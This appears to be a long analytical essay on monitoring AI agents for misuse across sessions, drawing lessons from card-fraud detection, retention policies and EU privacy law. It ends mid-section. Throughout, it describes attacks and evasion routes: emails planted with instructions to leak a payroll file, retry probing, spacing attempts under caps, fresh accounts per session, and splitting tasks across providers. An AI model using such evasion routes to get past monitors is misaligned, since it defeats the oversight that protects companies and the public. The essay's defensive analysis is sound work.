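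Silence is harder on honest users, who can't appeal a flag they don't know about and may waste hours looking for a fault in their own software. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked after he asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the settings of a common programming tool. The error message named the policy and linked to a form for security professionals, so he knew at once what had happened and what to do about it, but an attacker would have learned from the message too.

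OpenAI's advice to blocked users creates a further problem for monitors that count refusals. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells people whose permitted request is blocked to try again with a narrower scope. Someone who follows this advice produces a refusal and then a reworded attempt, which is the pattern such a monitor is meant to detect. At a minimum, a provider that suggests retrying shouldn't count the first few retries.

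A reasonable compromise is to tell users promptly that their account is restricted and how to appeal, without naming the request or rule that caused it. If the defender sends these notices once a day, an attacker who has made 30 attempts learns only that at least one raised a flag. An honest user may wait up to a day for the notice, which is acceptable for a hold on outside emails but not for a complete lockout.

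### Busy fleets, patient attackers and lockouts

Companies now run large numbers of agents at once, so a low cap would stop them long before it stopped an attacker. Anthropic's service for hosted agents allows an organisation up to 300 requests per minute to create agents, sessions and other resources. Using them all for sessions would start 432,000 episodes a day. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of those, the organisation would reach ten false flags in about 33 minutes.

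Counting flags for each target would work better than raising the cap in proportion to traffic, because an attacker can easily generate harmless traffic. A fleet that updates software for thousands of customers will have its false flags scattered over many projects, while an attacker who wants one particular file has to keep coming back to it. Counting by target doesn't help against an attacker who will accept any file.

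A patient attacker can stay under a cap that resets. If a company allows three refusals a week, he can make 156 attempts in a year, which gives him a 79% chance of success if each attempt has a 1% chance. The company could instead close an account at its tenth refusal within a year. This would limit his chance of success to about 10%, provided every failed attempt counted as a refusal. An honest employee who makes 5,000 requests a year would have about a 3% chance of losing her account, so the company would wrongly lock out about 13 of its 400 employees each year. Some of them would be the same security engineers each year, because a monitor's errors aren't really independent.

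But if the monitor flags only 5% of the attacker's attempts, the tenth flag comes after 200 attempts on average, and his chance of success is back to 84%. So a long memory helps little when the monitor rarely flags an attempt.

Attackers can also use a cap to lock other people out. As with the planted emails, an outsider can raise alarms in an employee's sessions until the system blocks her. Similarly, a customer who raises alarms through an app built on OpenAI's models could cause OpenAI to suspend the whole organisation's access to its cybersecurity models, if the developer hasn't given each user a separate identifier. With identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only that user, after human review and warnings. But its general safety guide says that it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so OpenAI needs to get that kind of block right the first time.

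The company with the email agent can limit the damage by locking the action instead of the person. After repeated alarms about the payroll file, it could require an administrator's approval before anyone's agent sends that file outside the company. The employee whose inbox received the emails could still do the rest of her work, and the attacker couldn't get around the lock by using new accounts or addresses.

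### Trusted access

Security professionals are the honest users most likely to look like attackers, and providers now let them apply for fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026: Defense Access, Red Team Access for people who test systems by attacking them, and Specialized Access. Applicants must prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections in place. Individuals can get only the first tier, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation that applies for the third. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days and can later narrow or withdraw access.

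OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for signing in. OpenAI can still block or slow an approved user's request, or send it to a different model. It doesn't explain the checks behind a failed verification, and its support staff can't overrule the result. It also had to remove some people's Blue access and ask them to apply again after it found a technical error in its verification process.

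These programmes can make records of unverified users more informative. Suppose 100 accounts have repeated cybersecurity flags, and 90 of them belong to honest professionals. If 60 of the professionals get verified, the remaining 40 accounts include all ten attackers, whose share rises from 10% to 25%. The provider can then respond to flags on those accounts more quickly, though three out of four would still belong to honest people.

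Verified accounts become more attractive to thieves for the same reason. Anthropic is therefore phasing out API keys for Defense Access, since anyone who steals a key can use it. Until 15 December 2026, members can use keys that expire after seven days. After that, they must connect in other ways and use phishing-resistant sign-in.

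## What fraud detection teaches

Card companies faced the situation in premise 4 long before AI agents existed. They have to judge each payment quickly, nearly all payments are honest, and a thief whose first attempt fails can try again at another shop. Their fraud detection systems depend on records of earlier payments, so these systems offer the best practical evidence on whether a stateful monitor can act in time without too many false alarms. Card companies also have several advantages that companies running AI agents mostly lack.

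### How card companies check a payment

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on one in daily use at a payment company. It has five layers:

1. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the balance, the status of the card and the number of attempts.
2. Blocking rules refuse payments that are clearly fraudulent, using only the information in the request.
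3. Scoring rules compare the payment with the card's history. For example, a rule might give a fraud score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent.
4. A statistical model, trained on past payments, estimates the probability of fraud from many features at once.
5. Investigators examine the riskiest cases, phone the cardholders and block any card that a thief has used.

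Only the first two layers act before the payment goes through. The card's history is checked afterwards, so it mainly protects the next payment. That still helps a lot, because thieves often use a stolen card several times. A later check would help the company with the email agent less, since one email is enough to leak the payroll file.

The features in the third and fourth layers are mostly simple numbers. A velocity feature counts how often something has happened in a recent period. A behavioural profile describes what is normal for one customer, such as her average spending per week and where she usually shops. Other features link accounts, for example because two customers have used the same phone. A monitor for the email agent could compute close equivalents:

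| Feature | Card payment | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Payments in the past hour | Emails to outside addresses in the past hour |
| Profile | Amount compared with the customer's average | Number of files opened compared with similar tasks |
| Novelty | First payment from this device | First email to this recipient |
| Link | Several accounts on one device | Several senders asking for replies to one address |

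These features can flag a payment that looks ordinary in itself but is unusual for that customer. Card companies often calculate the profiles in advance, so they can check a payment without going through the customer's whole history.

### Guesses spread over hundreds of shops

A velocity feature is useful only if it counts events in the right place. In *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (2017), Ali, Arief and colleagues at Newcastle University tested whether someone with a card number could guess the card's other details by trying them on shopping websites. They used their own cards and examined 389 popular sites.

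Of the sites that allowed guessing, 276 limited it to between six and ten attempts, and only six had no limit. But each site counted only the attempts made there. By spreading their guesses over many sites, the researchers found the missing details of all seven of their Visa cards. Visa's network did not stop them even after thousands of attempts. Mastercard's network detected the guessing after fewer than ten attempts, even though those were also on different sites.

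The shops kept records, but each had too little of the series to notice anything. An email monitor that counts separately for each employee has the same problem.

Ali and colleagues then notified 36 of the sites. Four weeks later, 28 had changed nothing. One of the other eight had replaced unlimited guessing with a limit of 100 attempts per card per day. Two had started asking for an additional detail, which may have made matters worse, because attackers could now use those sites to test guesses about that detail too. A strict limit at one shop would have achieved little, since attackers could move to another.

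According to Ali and colleagues, the solution was either for all shops to ask for the same details or for someone to see all the attempts on a card. The 3D Secure system already allowed the second, because it sends the check to the bank that issued the card. Only 47 of the 389 sites used it. Shops had a good reason to avoid it, because up to 43% of customers in the United States and 55% in China gave up on the purchase at the extra login screen.

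A card network can detect this kind of guessing without knowing who is responsible, because every guess involves the same card. A monitor of the email agent could similarly count attempts on the payroll file. But the arsonist who asks about wiring and cables never names a target, so the monitor has nothing comparable to count.

### What Visa does about card testing now

Visa has since built more network-wide defences against card testing, in which criminals use software to try large numbers of card details and find out which ones work. Visa (2024) put the resulting fraud losses at $1.1 billion a year and introduced a score for the likelihood that a payment is part of such an attack. A bank receives the score within 20 milliseconds and can use it to decide whether to approve the payment. The score therefore brings evidence from other payments into the decision itself, unlike the model that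 Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe.

Visa trained the scoring model on more than 15 billion transactions and reports that the model cut the false-positive rate by 85% compared with other risk models. Without the rate itself, we can't tell how many honest customers the model still flags. But the announcement shows that a company can draw on patterns from billions of transactions quickly enough to act on them.

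Visa also puts pressure on acquirers, the banks that process payments for shops. According to its fact sheet, Visa's Acquirer Monitoring Program requires them to keep shops below two monthly thresholds for card testing: 300,000 test transactions, and 20% of all the shop's requests for approval. Visa makes the bank responsible because many shops have little reason to act on their own, as the 28 unchanged websites suggest. An AI provider could similarly require developers who build on its models to keep probing through their apps below a certain level. But Visa's thresholds are much too high to catch somebody guessing the details of a single card, so they could only supplement the score.

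According to Visa, accounts that criminals have tested have 22 times the fraud rate of regular accounts, so a record of card testing is strong evidence about later payments. Nobody has published a corresponding figure for agents. To judge the value of the company's record of Monday's blocked email, we would need to know how much more likely an attack on the payroll file is in the days after a blocked attempt than at other times.

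### When attacks are rare

Suppose an AI provider handles a million sessions, 100 of which are attacks, and its monitor has 80% recall. The monitor catches 80 attacks, and the number of false alarms depends on how it classifies the other 999,900 sessions.

| False-positive rate per session | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
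| 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 0.001% | 80 | 10 | 89% |

Better recall hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught all 100 attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, that share would rise only from 0.8% to 1.0%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. Its example is a small office whose computers produce a million log entries a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

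Axelsson also thought that people receiving the alarms would lose patience early. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but research on power stations and factories suggested that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. By that standard, even the 0.01% false-positive rate is too high. The clustering monitor that Brown and colleagues tested in 2026 wrongly flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations at its stricter setting, about 150 times that rate.

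Remembering can improve these odds because the provider can wait for several flags before it acts. Say the million sessions come from 100,000 accounts with ten sessions each, and ten of the accounts belong to attackers who attack in every session. The monitor still has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate per session, but the provider now reviews an account only after its third flag. If the monitor's errors are independent, all ten attackers will almost certainly reach three flags, and so will about 11 honest customers. Nearly half of the reviewed accounts then belong to attackers, although the monitor is no better at judging any single session.

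This improvement is fragile. If all the false flags fall on the same 1,000 customers, perhaps because they are security engineers, the false-positive rate per session is still 1%, but the provider has to review 1,010 accounts to find ten attackers, so only about 1% of reviews find one. Attackers who open a new account for every session never reach three flags, and an attacker who keeps the same account has had at least three sessions before anyone reviews it.

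Fraud departments often start from the number of cases they can review and use a model to select the riskiest. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. They tested their method on more than 75 million real online payments, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. In the larger of their two datasets, an average of 37 of the 100 cards they selected each day had been used for fraud. That is useful to investigators, but automatically blocking all 100 cards would have affected mostly honest people. Fraud was also about 24 times as common in that dataset as attacks are in the example above.

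Their results show why comparing monitors by AUC, as several studies of agents do, can mislead. A model trained on all the most recent payments had the highest AUC, 0.96, but only 30 of the 100 cards it selected were fraudulent. The method that found 37 had an AUC of 0.94. AUC measures how well a model ranks all payments, including millions that nobody would review, whereas investigators only care about the top of the list.

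### A fraud detector for agents

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, applied these methods to agents directly. Before the agent carries out an action, their detector calculates 42 features in five groups:

- Prompt features (11) describe the current text, including its length and any suspicious keywords.
- Session features (8) count things like retries, refused actions and the number of different tools used so far.
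- Tool features (6) record which tool the agent wants to use and whether it suits the user's request.
- Context features (6) record whether the agent has read untrusted content or sensitive files.
- Trajectory features (11) describe how risk develops over several turns. They include bursts of risky actions, a first email to a new recipient, and the number of turns between opening a sensitive file and sending something outside.

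A model made up of 180 small decision trees turns the features into a risk score *r*, which the system compares with two thresholds, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂. The system allows the action if *r* is below *τ*₁, blocks it if *r* is at least *τ*₂, and restricts the agent in between, for example by asking the user for confirmation. This is a simple form of the graded responses that rate limits also need.

Yu and colleagues compared the detector with versions that used a 4-billion-parameter language model to read the text. They calculated precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall for each point in a session where the detector gave a score. The last column is the share of attacks each detector stopped before they did any harm.

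| Detector | AUC | Precision | Recall | Time per check | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, current turn only | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 43 ms | 15% |
| Language model, last three turns | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 43 ms | 77% |
| Fraud-style features | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 4.6 ms | 92% |

The detector stopped 92% of attacks with a recall of only 66% because it can miss the early turns of an attack and still block the last one. It was also more than nine times as fast as the language models, even though it needed only an ordinary processor and they ran on a graphics card. A company could easily afford to run it on every action.

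To see which features mattered, Yu and colleagues retrained the detector with different groups of features removed. With all five groups, this version stopped 94% of attacks. It stopped 76% without the trajectory features and 87% with only those features. Tool features alone stopped none. Removing the context features raised the rate from 94% to 97%, so the other groups probably already capture much of what they measure.

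These results are less impressive than they look, because the researchers generated all the sessions from templates. The attacks followed four patterns, such as opening a sensitive file and then emailing it to an outsider, and several of the trajectory features measure exactly those patterns, so it is unsurprising that they performed best. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results of the single-turn detectors to how they designed the data, which spread the evidence of an attack over several turns.

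The precision of 0.90 is also hard to interpret because half of the test sessions were attacks. If half of the points the detector scored were in attacks too, it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless points. At that rate, with one attack per 10,000 as in the provider's example, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

The more important limitation for our question is that every feature covers only one session. The detector counts retries and refused actions, which are what a probing attacker produces, but the counts reset to zero when he opens a new session. With little engineering work, the company could store the counts by sender or by file and load them at the start of the next episode, without showing them to the agent. Nobody has tested whether this would catch more attacks, or how many more employees it would flag. The study therefore supports using behavioural features that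 take little compute, but provides no direct evidence for remembering across episodes.

### Labels that come late or not at all

A fraud model needs examples labelled as fraudulent or genuine. Cardholders provide many of these labels by disputing payments they didn't make, which usually leads to a chargeback, where the bank reverses the payment. Such labels can take weeks to arrive. If nobody disputes a payment within a certain time, such as a month, the company assumes it was genuine. The only quick labels come from investigators, who can phone a cardholder on the same day.

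Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured how much the delay matters. In one experiment, investigators reported their findings on 100 cards every day, while the complete set of labels for each day arrived 15 days later. The table shows the average number of fraudulent cards among the 100 selected each day.

| How they trained the model | 2013 data | 2014–15 data |
|---|---|---|
| Once, with no updates | 20 | 23 |
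| Daily, on labels 15 days old | 24 | 24 |
| Daily, on all recent payments, as if every label were immediate | 27 | 31 |
| Daily, on investigators' findings only | 35 | 36 |
| Average of the models using old labels and investigators' findings | 38 | 38 |

Updating the model daily helped little when the labels were old. Investigators' findings on a few risky cards were more useful than immediate labels for every payment would have been. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that these findings concern difficult cases, similar to the ones at the top of the model's list, which it has to rank.

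Those findings are also biased, since investigators check only what the model already scores as risky and never see a new kind of fraud that gets a low score. Statisticians often correct for this sort of bias by giving more weight to cases that resemble the general population. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on the 2014–15 data with the model trained on investigators' findings, the number of fraudulent cards among the 100 fell from 32 to 26, because the correction had reduced the influence of the cases most likely to be fraud.

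Another approach is to have investigators check some payments because the results would help train the model. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) studies ways of choosing these payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubt that this approach is practical, because investigators who can make only 100 checks would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine.

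AI providers have much worse labels. Nobody receives a record of the arsonist's questions about wiring, as a cardholder does of fraudulent charges. If the payroll file leaks, the company may find out months later, or never, and may not be able to trace the leak to a session. A provider can learn about some of its wrongful bans from successful appeals, but not about the attacks it missed. If it copied the card companies' rule and treated every session without a complaint as harmless, the missed attacks would train its monitor to treat similar sessions as harmless.

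A provider also can't find many missed attacks by checking sessions at random. With 100 attacks in a million sessions, someone who reviewed 1,000 random sessions would have only about a 10% chance of finding even one. Spending part of the review time on sessions that scored just below the threshold makes more sense, because missed attacks are likely to be more common there. This still wouldn't find attacks to which the monitor gives very low scores.

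Labels also go out of date because people change their behaviour. Thieves invent new methods, and honest customers shop differently during the holidays. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues simulated a sudden change by joining payments from non-consecutive months. The share of selected cards that were fraudulent fell by 12.5% for a model using only old labels, and by 7.7% for one that also used investigators' findings.

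Agents probably change faster than shoppers. When a developer switches to a new model, the agent may start to open more files or use its tools in a different order, and a profile based on the old model could flag every employee at once. Attackers can also automate the search for a new method. A record of whom the company normally writes to should stay accurate longer than a record of how the agent usually works, because a new model doesn't change who the company's suppliers are.

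### Known losses and people to ask

A bank knows roughly what it will lose if it wrongly approves a payment, so it can work out how suspicious is too suspicious. Let *p* be the probability of fraud, *L* the loss if the payment is fraudulent and *C* the cost of refusing an honest customer. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

If a wrongful refusal costs the bank $10 in lost business and phone calls, it should refuse a $500 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 2%. For a $20 payment, the threshold is 33%. The bank at least has a dollar amount to start from, although real calculations are more complicated. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also warn that models designed to minimise losses may produce more false alarms than investigators can handle.

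The company could roughly estimate what a leak of the payroll file would cost in legal fees and compensation. A provider deciding whether to answer a question about overloaded circuits has almost no basis for such an estimate. The answer may be harmless, or it may complete a plan to burn down a house, and even then its contribution to the damage is unclear. The provider therefore has to choose its threshold largely by judgement. It also can't reverse a mistake, whereas a bank can often recover a payment or refund the customer.

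Fraud investigators also have the advantage of being able to ask the victim. The cardholder is a customer the bank has identified, and she usually wants to help because it's her money. Somebody who misuses an agent through his own account is both the customer and the suspect, so his answer is weak evidence. AI providers have also checked the identity of only some of their customers.

The outsider who emails the company's agent is a much closer match to a card thief. The employee, like a cardholder, can say whether she meant to send the file. The company knows its employees and usual suppliers, and it can count attempts on the payroll file in one place. Methods from fraud detection should therefore work better against planted instructions than against users who misuse a chatbot. They will probably work worst against the kind of attack in the proof by Sun and colleagues, where there is no target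 to count attempts on, no victim to ask and no unusual behaviour to detect.

### What AI companies share with one another

Mastercard could detect the guesses because payments from every shop went through its network. AI providers have no such network, so an attacker whom one provider bans can move to another that may know nothing about him.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry organisation whose members are the AI providers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, they signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats and worrying capabilities of advanced models. Slides by the forum list indicators of cyber threats among the things that members may share.

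Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation attempts. Anthropic says in its September 2026 misuse report that it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) covers the Open Secure AI Alliance's plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange.

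AI providers share signals in 2026, but their public arrangements are for exchanging findings. None has announced anything like Visa's score, which combines evidence from the whole network while a payment is waiting for approval. A finding that arrives a week later is too late to stop the current campaign, though it can help a provider recognise the attacker's next one.

The law may be one obstacle. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, the Forum's director, Meserole, asks for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Privacy law also sets limits. Meserole advises against sharing too much, because important signals could get lost in a growing volume of technical information. This is the same problem Axelsson describes, with other companies' false alarms added to a company's own.

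A shared live count would also be less useful for AI providers than for card networks. A card's details are the same at every shop, so a thief can spread his guesses over many shops. An attacker who is refused by one company's model learns much less about what another company's model will accept, so he gains little by spreading his attempts to break one particular agent over several providers. He gains more by splitting up a task, because he can ask one provider about wiring and another about cables and combine the answers himself. Providers would have to compare their customers' ordinary requests to notice this, which is far more intrusive than exchanging reports about known attackers.

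Sharing the text of planted instructions is easier to justify. An outsider can email the same hidden instructions to agents at many companies, and the Gray Swan competition showed that the same instructions can work on several models. A provider that catches such an email could share the instructions and the address where the agent was told to send data. Other providers could then check incoming messages for both without learning anything about the customer who received the email.

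## What remembering costs in privacy

Sharing the text of a planted email exposes almost nobody, but a monitor that remembers across episodes usually has to store much more. Premise 5 is that remembering is worth the loss of privacy. The size of that loss depends on what the records contain, how long they last and who can get hold of them, and a company has some control over all three.

### What an agent's record contains

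When the employee asks her agent to answer a supplier's question, a full record of the session includes her request, the supplier's email, the files the agent opened and the draft it wrote. A chatbot's record is mostly what the user chose to type, but an agent's record also includes whatever the agent came across, which the user may never have read. If the search for the contract turned up an email from a colleague who mentioned her own cancer treatment, that email is now in the monitor's store. A coding agent's record may contain unreleased source code, or a password that somebody left in a settings file.

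Some agents can access far more than one mailbox. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. A few months of records from such an agent could cover most of a person's working and private life.

The employee has a contract with her employer, and the employer has one with the AI provider. But the supplier and the sick colleague have agreed to nothing and probably don't know the record exists.

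Linking sessions also reveals things that no single session contains. An employee's question about notice periods reveals little by itself, but together with questions about a competitor's office address and moving a pension, it suggests that she is about to resign. Anyone with access to the monitor's records can infer this by combining weak signals, the same method the monitor uses to catch attackers.

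### Five kinds of harm

Collecting records can do harm even if none of them leak. A manager with access could search records meant for catching attackers to find out who has been asking about trade unions.

A breach exposes the records to strangers. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, containing more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. An attacker who wants the payroll file might find it easier to steal the monitor's copy than to trick the agent.

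Courts can also demand records. In May 2025, a US judge in *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations users had erased. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. In November, the court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute. A second judge upheld that order in January 2026.

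A company can therefore keep a promise to delete data after 30 days only if the law allows it. Data that the company never stored is much safer. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026), OpenAI said that the order didn't affect its customers with zero data retention, because it had never had their data.

Wrongful suspicion falls mostly on people such as the security engineer, and longer records make it more likely.

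People may also avoid asking legitimate questions because they expect someone to read them. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that traffic to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles dropped after the 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Other events could have contributed, and reading an encyclopedia is different from using an agent at work. Still, an employee who wonders whether her manager's behaviour counts as harassment may well decide not to ask the company's agent.

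A measure that reduces one of these harms can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Encryption helps against thieves but not against a manager who has the key. Human review protects people from wrongful suspicion but lets another person read their email.

### What the providers keep

The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI kept from business customers' use of their models in late November 2026, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's data guide for developers.

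| Data | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | At least 30 days for the strongest models | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs |
| Requests flagged for misuse | Up to two years | Longer than 30 days if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
| Sessions of agents that the provider hosts | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Requests under zero data retention | Nothing after the response, unless flagged | Nothing, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |

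Approved business customers can get zero data retention, but it doesn't cover everything they do. Under its standard zero-retention arrangement, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged text for up to two years. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and have people read it.

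On both commercial and consumer plans, Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. A score may therefore remain for up to five years after the conversation that could have shown it was wrong is deleted.

An employer may hold a longer record than either provider needs for safety. Anthropic's Compliance API lets organisations retrieve transcripts of their employees' Claude Code sessions, which are kept for six years by default.

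Anthropic has a stricter rule for its strongest models. According to its *Covered Models*, every Fable and Mythos model from 5 to 5.2 requires at least 30 days' retention by default, on every platform that offers it. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026. Anthropic justifies it by saying that some misuse can be detected only across many requests, and one of its examples is Best-of-N jailbreaking, the simplest form of probing.

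Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test for AI models, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions.

In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposed an alternative that looks for patterns across interactions without giving OpenAI staff access to the text. OpenAI accepts that judging each interaction alone misses people who repeatedly probe safeguards or coordinate across accounts. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system and let eligible customers use Fable under zero retention in the meantime. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as a retreat after pushback from businesses. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else.

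### Monitoring when the provider keeps nothing

A monitor that stores nothing between episodes can still check a whole episode, because the software normally sends the conversation so far with each request. It can also block dangerous actions. For example, it can require approval for messages to anyone the company has never written to, using only the current action and the company's address book.

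If the provider is allowed to keep scores, it can also count how often each organisation's requests look suspicious. But a count for the whole organisation easily hides a slow attacker. If 80 of the company's 8,000 daily requests are harmless but score above 0.3, an outsider whose daily email scores 0.4 only raises the count to 81.

When investigators discover a new kind of attack, they also can't search last month's requests for earlier attempts.

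OpenAI and Anthropic now try to recover some of this by storing records with the customer. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, began to reach customers in September 2026. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide to the fine print, and OpenAI's own announcement describe the steps:

1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for storage, or a sampling rule selects it.
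2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index but no copy.
3. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
4. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only its category and severity.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November. Its software analyses a rolling window of the customer's traffic and sends alerts to the customer's own security team. The alerts contain no prompts or responses, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

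These systems still keep records. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层* (2026) that nothing can detect behaviour over time without keeping something from earlier. The provider's software must also be able to read the records, even if the provider's employees can't. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* criticises both companies for blurring this difference and notes that, as of August, neither had published an independent audit.

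Storing only some interactions weakens detection of split tasks. The arsonist's three questions look harmless, so a classifier probably won't refer them, and they will then be stored only if the sampling rule picks them. At a hypothetical sampling rate of 5%, the chance of storing at least two of the three is 0.7%. A system that stores every interaction in the window avoids this problem.

Storing each customer's data separately also makes it harder to connect attacks on different customers. If an outsider emails the same hidden instructions to 30 companies and no text leaves any company's storage, the provider may see 30 alerts of the same category without knowing that the wording matches.

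The customer's security team now also has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A bank can probably do that, but a company of 400 people may not have anyone available at night. A customer that is misusing the model won't act on alerts about its own behaviour, so the provider still needs some signal of its own.

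OpenAI offers none of these options on consumer plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero retention never applied to those plans.

### What European law requires

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, covers any information about an identifiable person, so it protects the supplier and the sick colleague as well as the employee. It doesn't forbid a monitor from remembering. A company can usually rely on its legitimate interest in security, provided that people's rights and interests don't outweigh it. But Article 5 limits what the company may do with the records:

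- Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), restricts personal data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. If a count of attempts on the payroll file would do the job, the company will struggle to justify keeping the text of every email.
- Storage limitation, in Article 5(1)(e), forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires. The law sets no number of days, so the company has to choose a period and be able to defend it.

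Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such a decision is lawful only if it's necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person must be able to give their side, contest the outcome and get a human to intervene.

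Refusing to send one email probably isn't significant enough for the rule to apply, but closing an account that someone needs for their livelihood could be. A company can't avoid the rule just by having a person sign off on the score. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score counted as a decision under the rule if lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a monitor's score could count as the decision if a manager disciplines an employee mainly because of it.

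The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires record-keeping for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of organisations that use the systems.

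These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). It postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which include all three articles. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

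The six-month minimum conflicts with the GDPR less than it seems to. The AI Act requires logs of events, which needn't include the full text of every email, and the minimum doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. An agent that only searches mail and drafts replies probably isn't high-risk anyway. The company's monitor might be high-risk if managers use it to evaluate employees, because Annex III includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour.

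### Ways to remember less

The simplest way to remember less is to delete records sooner. But if the company reviews a sender only once five related attempts are on record, a patient attacker who knows this spaces out his attempts so that no more than four are on record at once. The table assumes that the monitor recognises every attempt still on record and that each attempt has a 1% chance of success.

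| Records kept for | Attacker tries every | Attempts in a year | Chance of success | Requests in the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 days | 183 | 84% | 56,000 |
| 30 days | 8 days | 46 | 37% | 240,000 |
| 90 days | 23 days | 16 | 15% | 720,000 |
| 365 days | 92 days | 4 | 4% | 2,920,000 |

Longer retention helps against this attacker, but the company has to store 12 times as many requests to get from 37% to 4%. Short retention doesn't protect the newest records, which a thief or a court could still obtain.

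#### Fingerprints and scores

A company can store hashed fingerprints instead of text, using the method from image detection. Such records can be compatible with zero retention. For example, one feature of Anthropic's API briefly keeps a fingerprint of each request to compare with the next, without storing the prompt. Hashes work well for details an attacker has to repeat exactly, such as the address where he wants the payroll file sent, but they miss a request he has thoroughly reworded.

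A hash still reveals the original data to anyone who can guess it. A modern graphics card can hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in seconds and look for a match. Mixing in a secret key prevents this for everyone except the company and anyone else who has the key.

Storing scores instead of text reveals less about what someone wrote, but scores can still be damaging. A list of employees flagged for "cyber misuse" is sensitive even without an explanation. Scores also can't be used to link two versions of one attack or to prove that a flagged person is innocent.

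#### Embeddings

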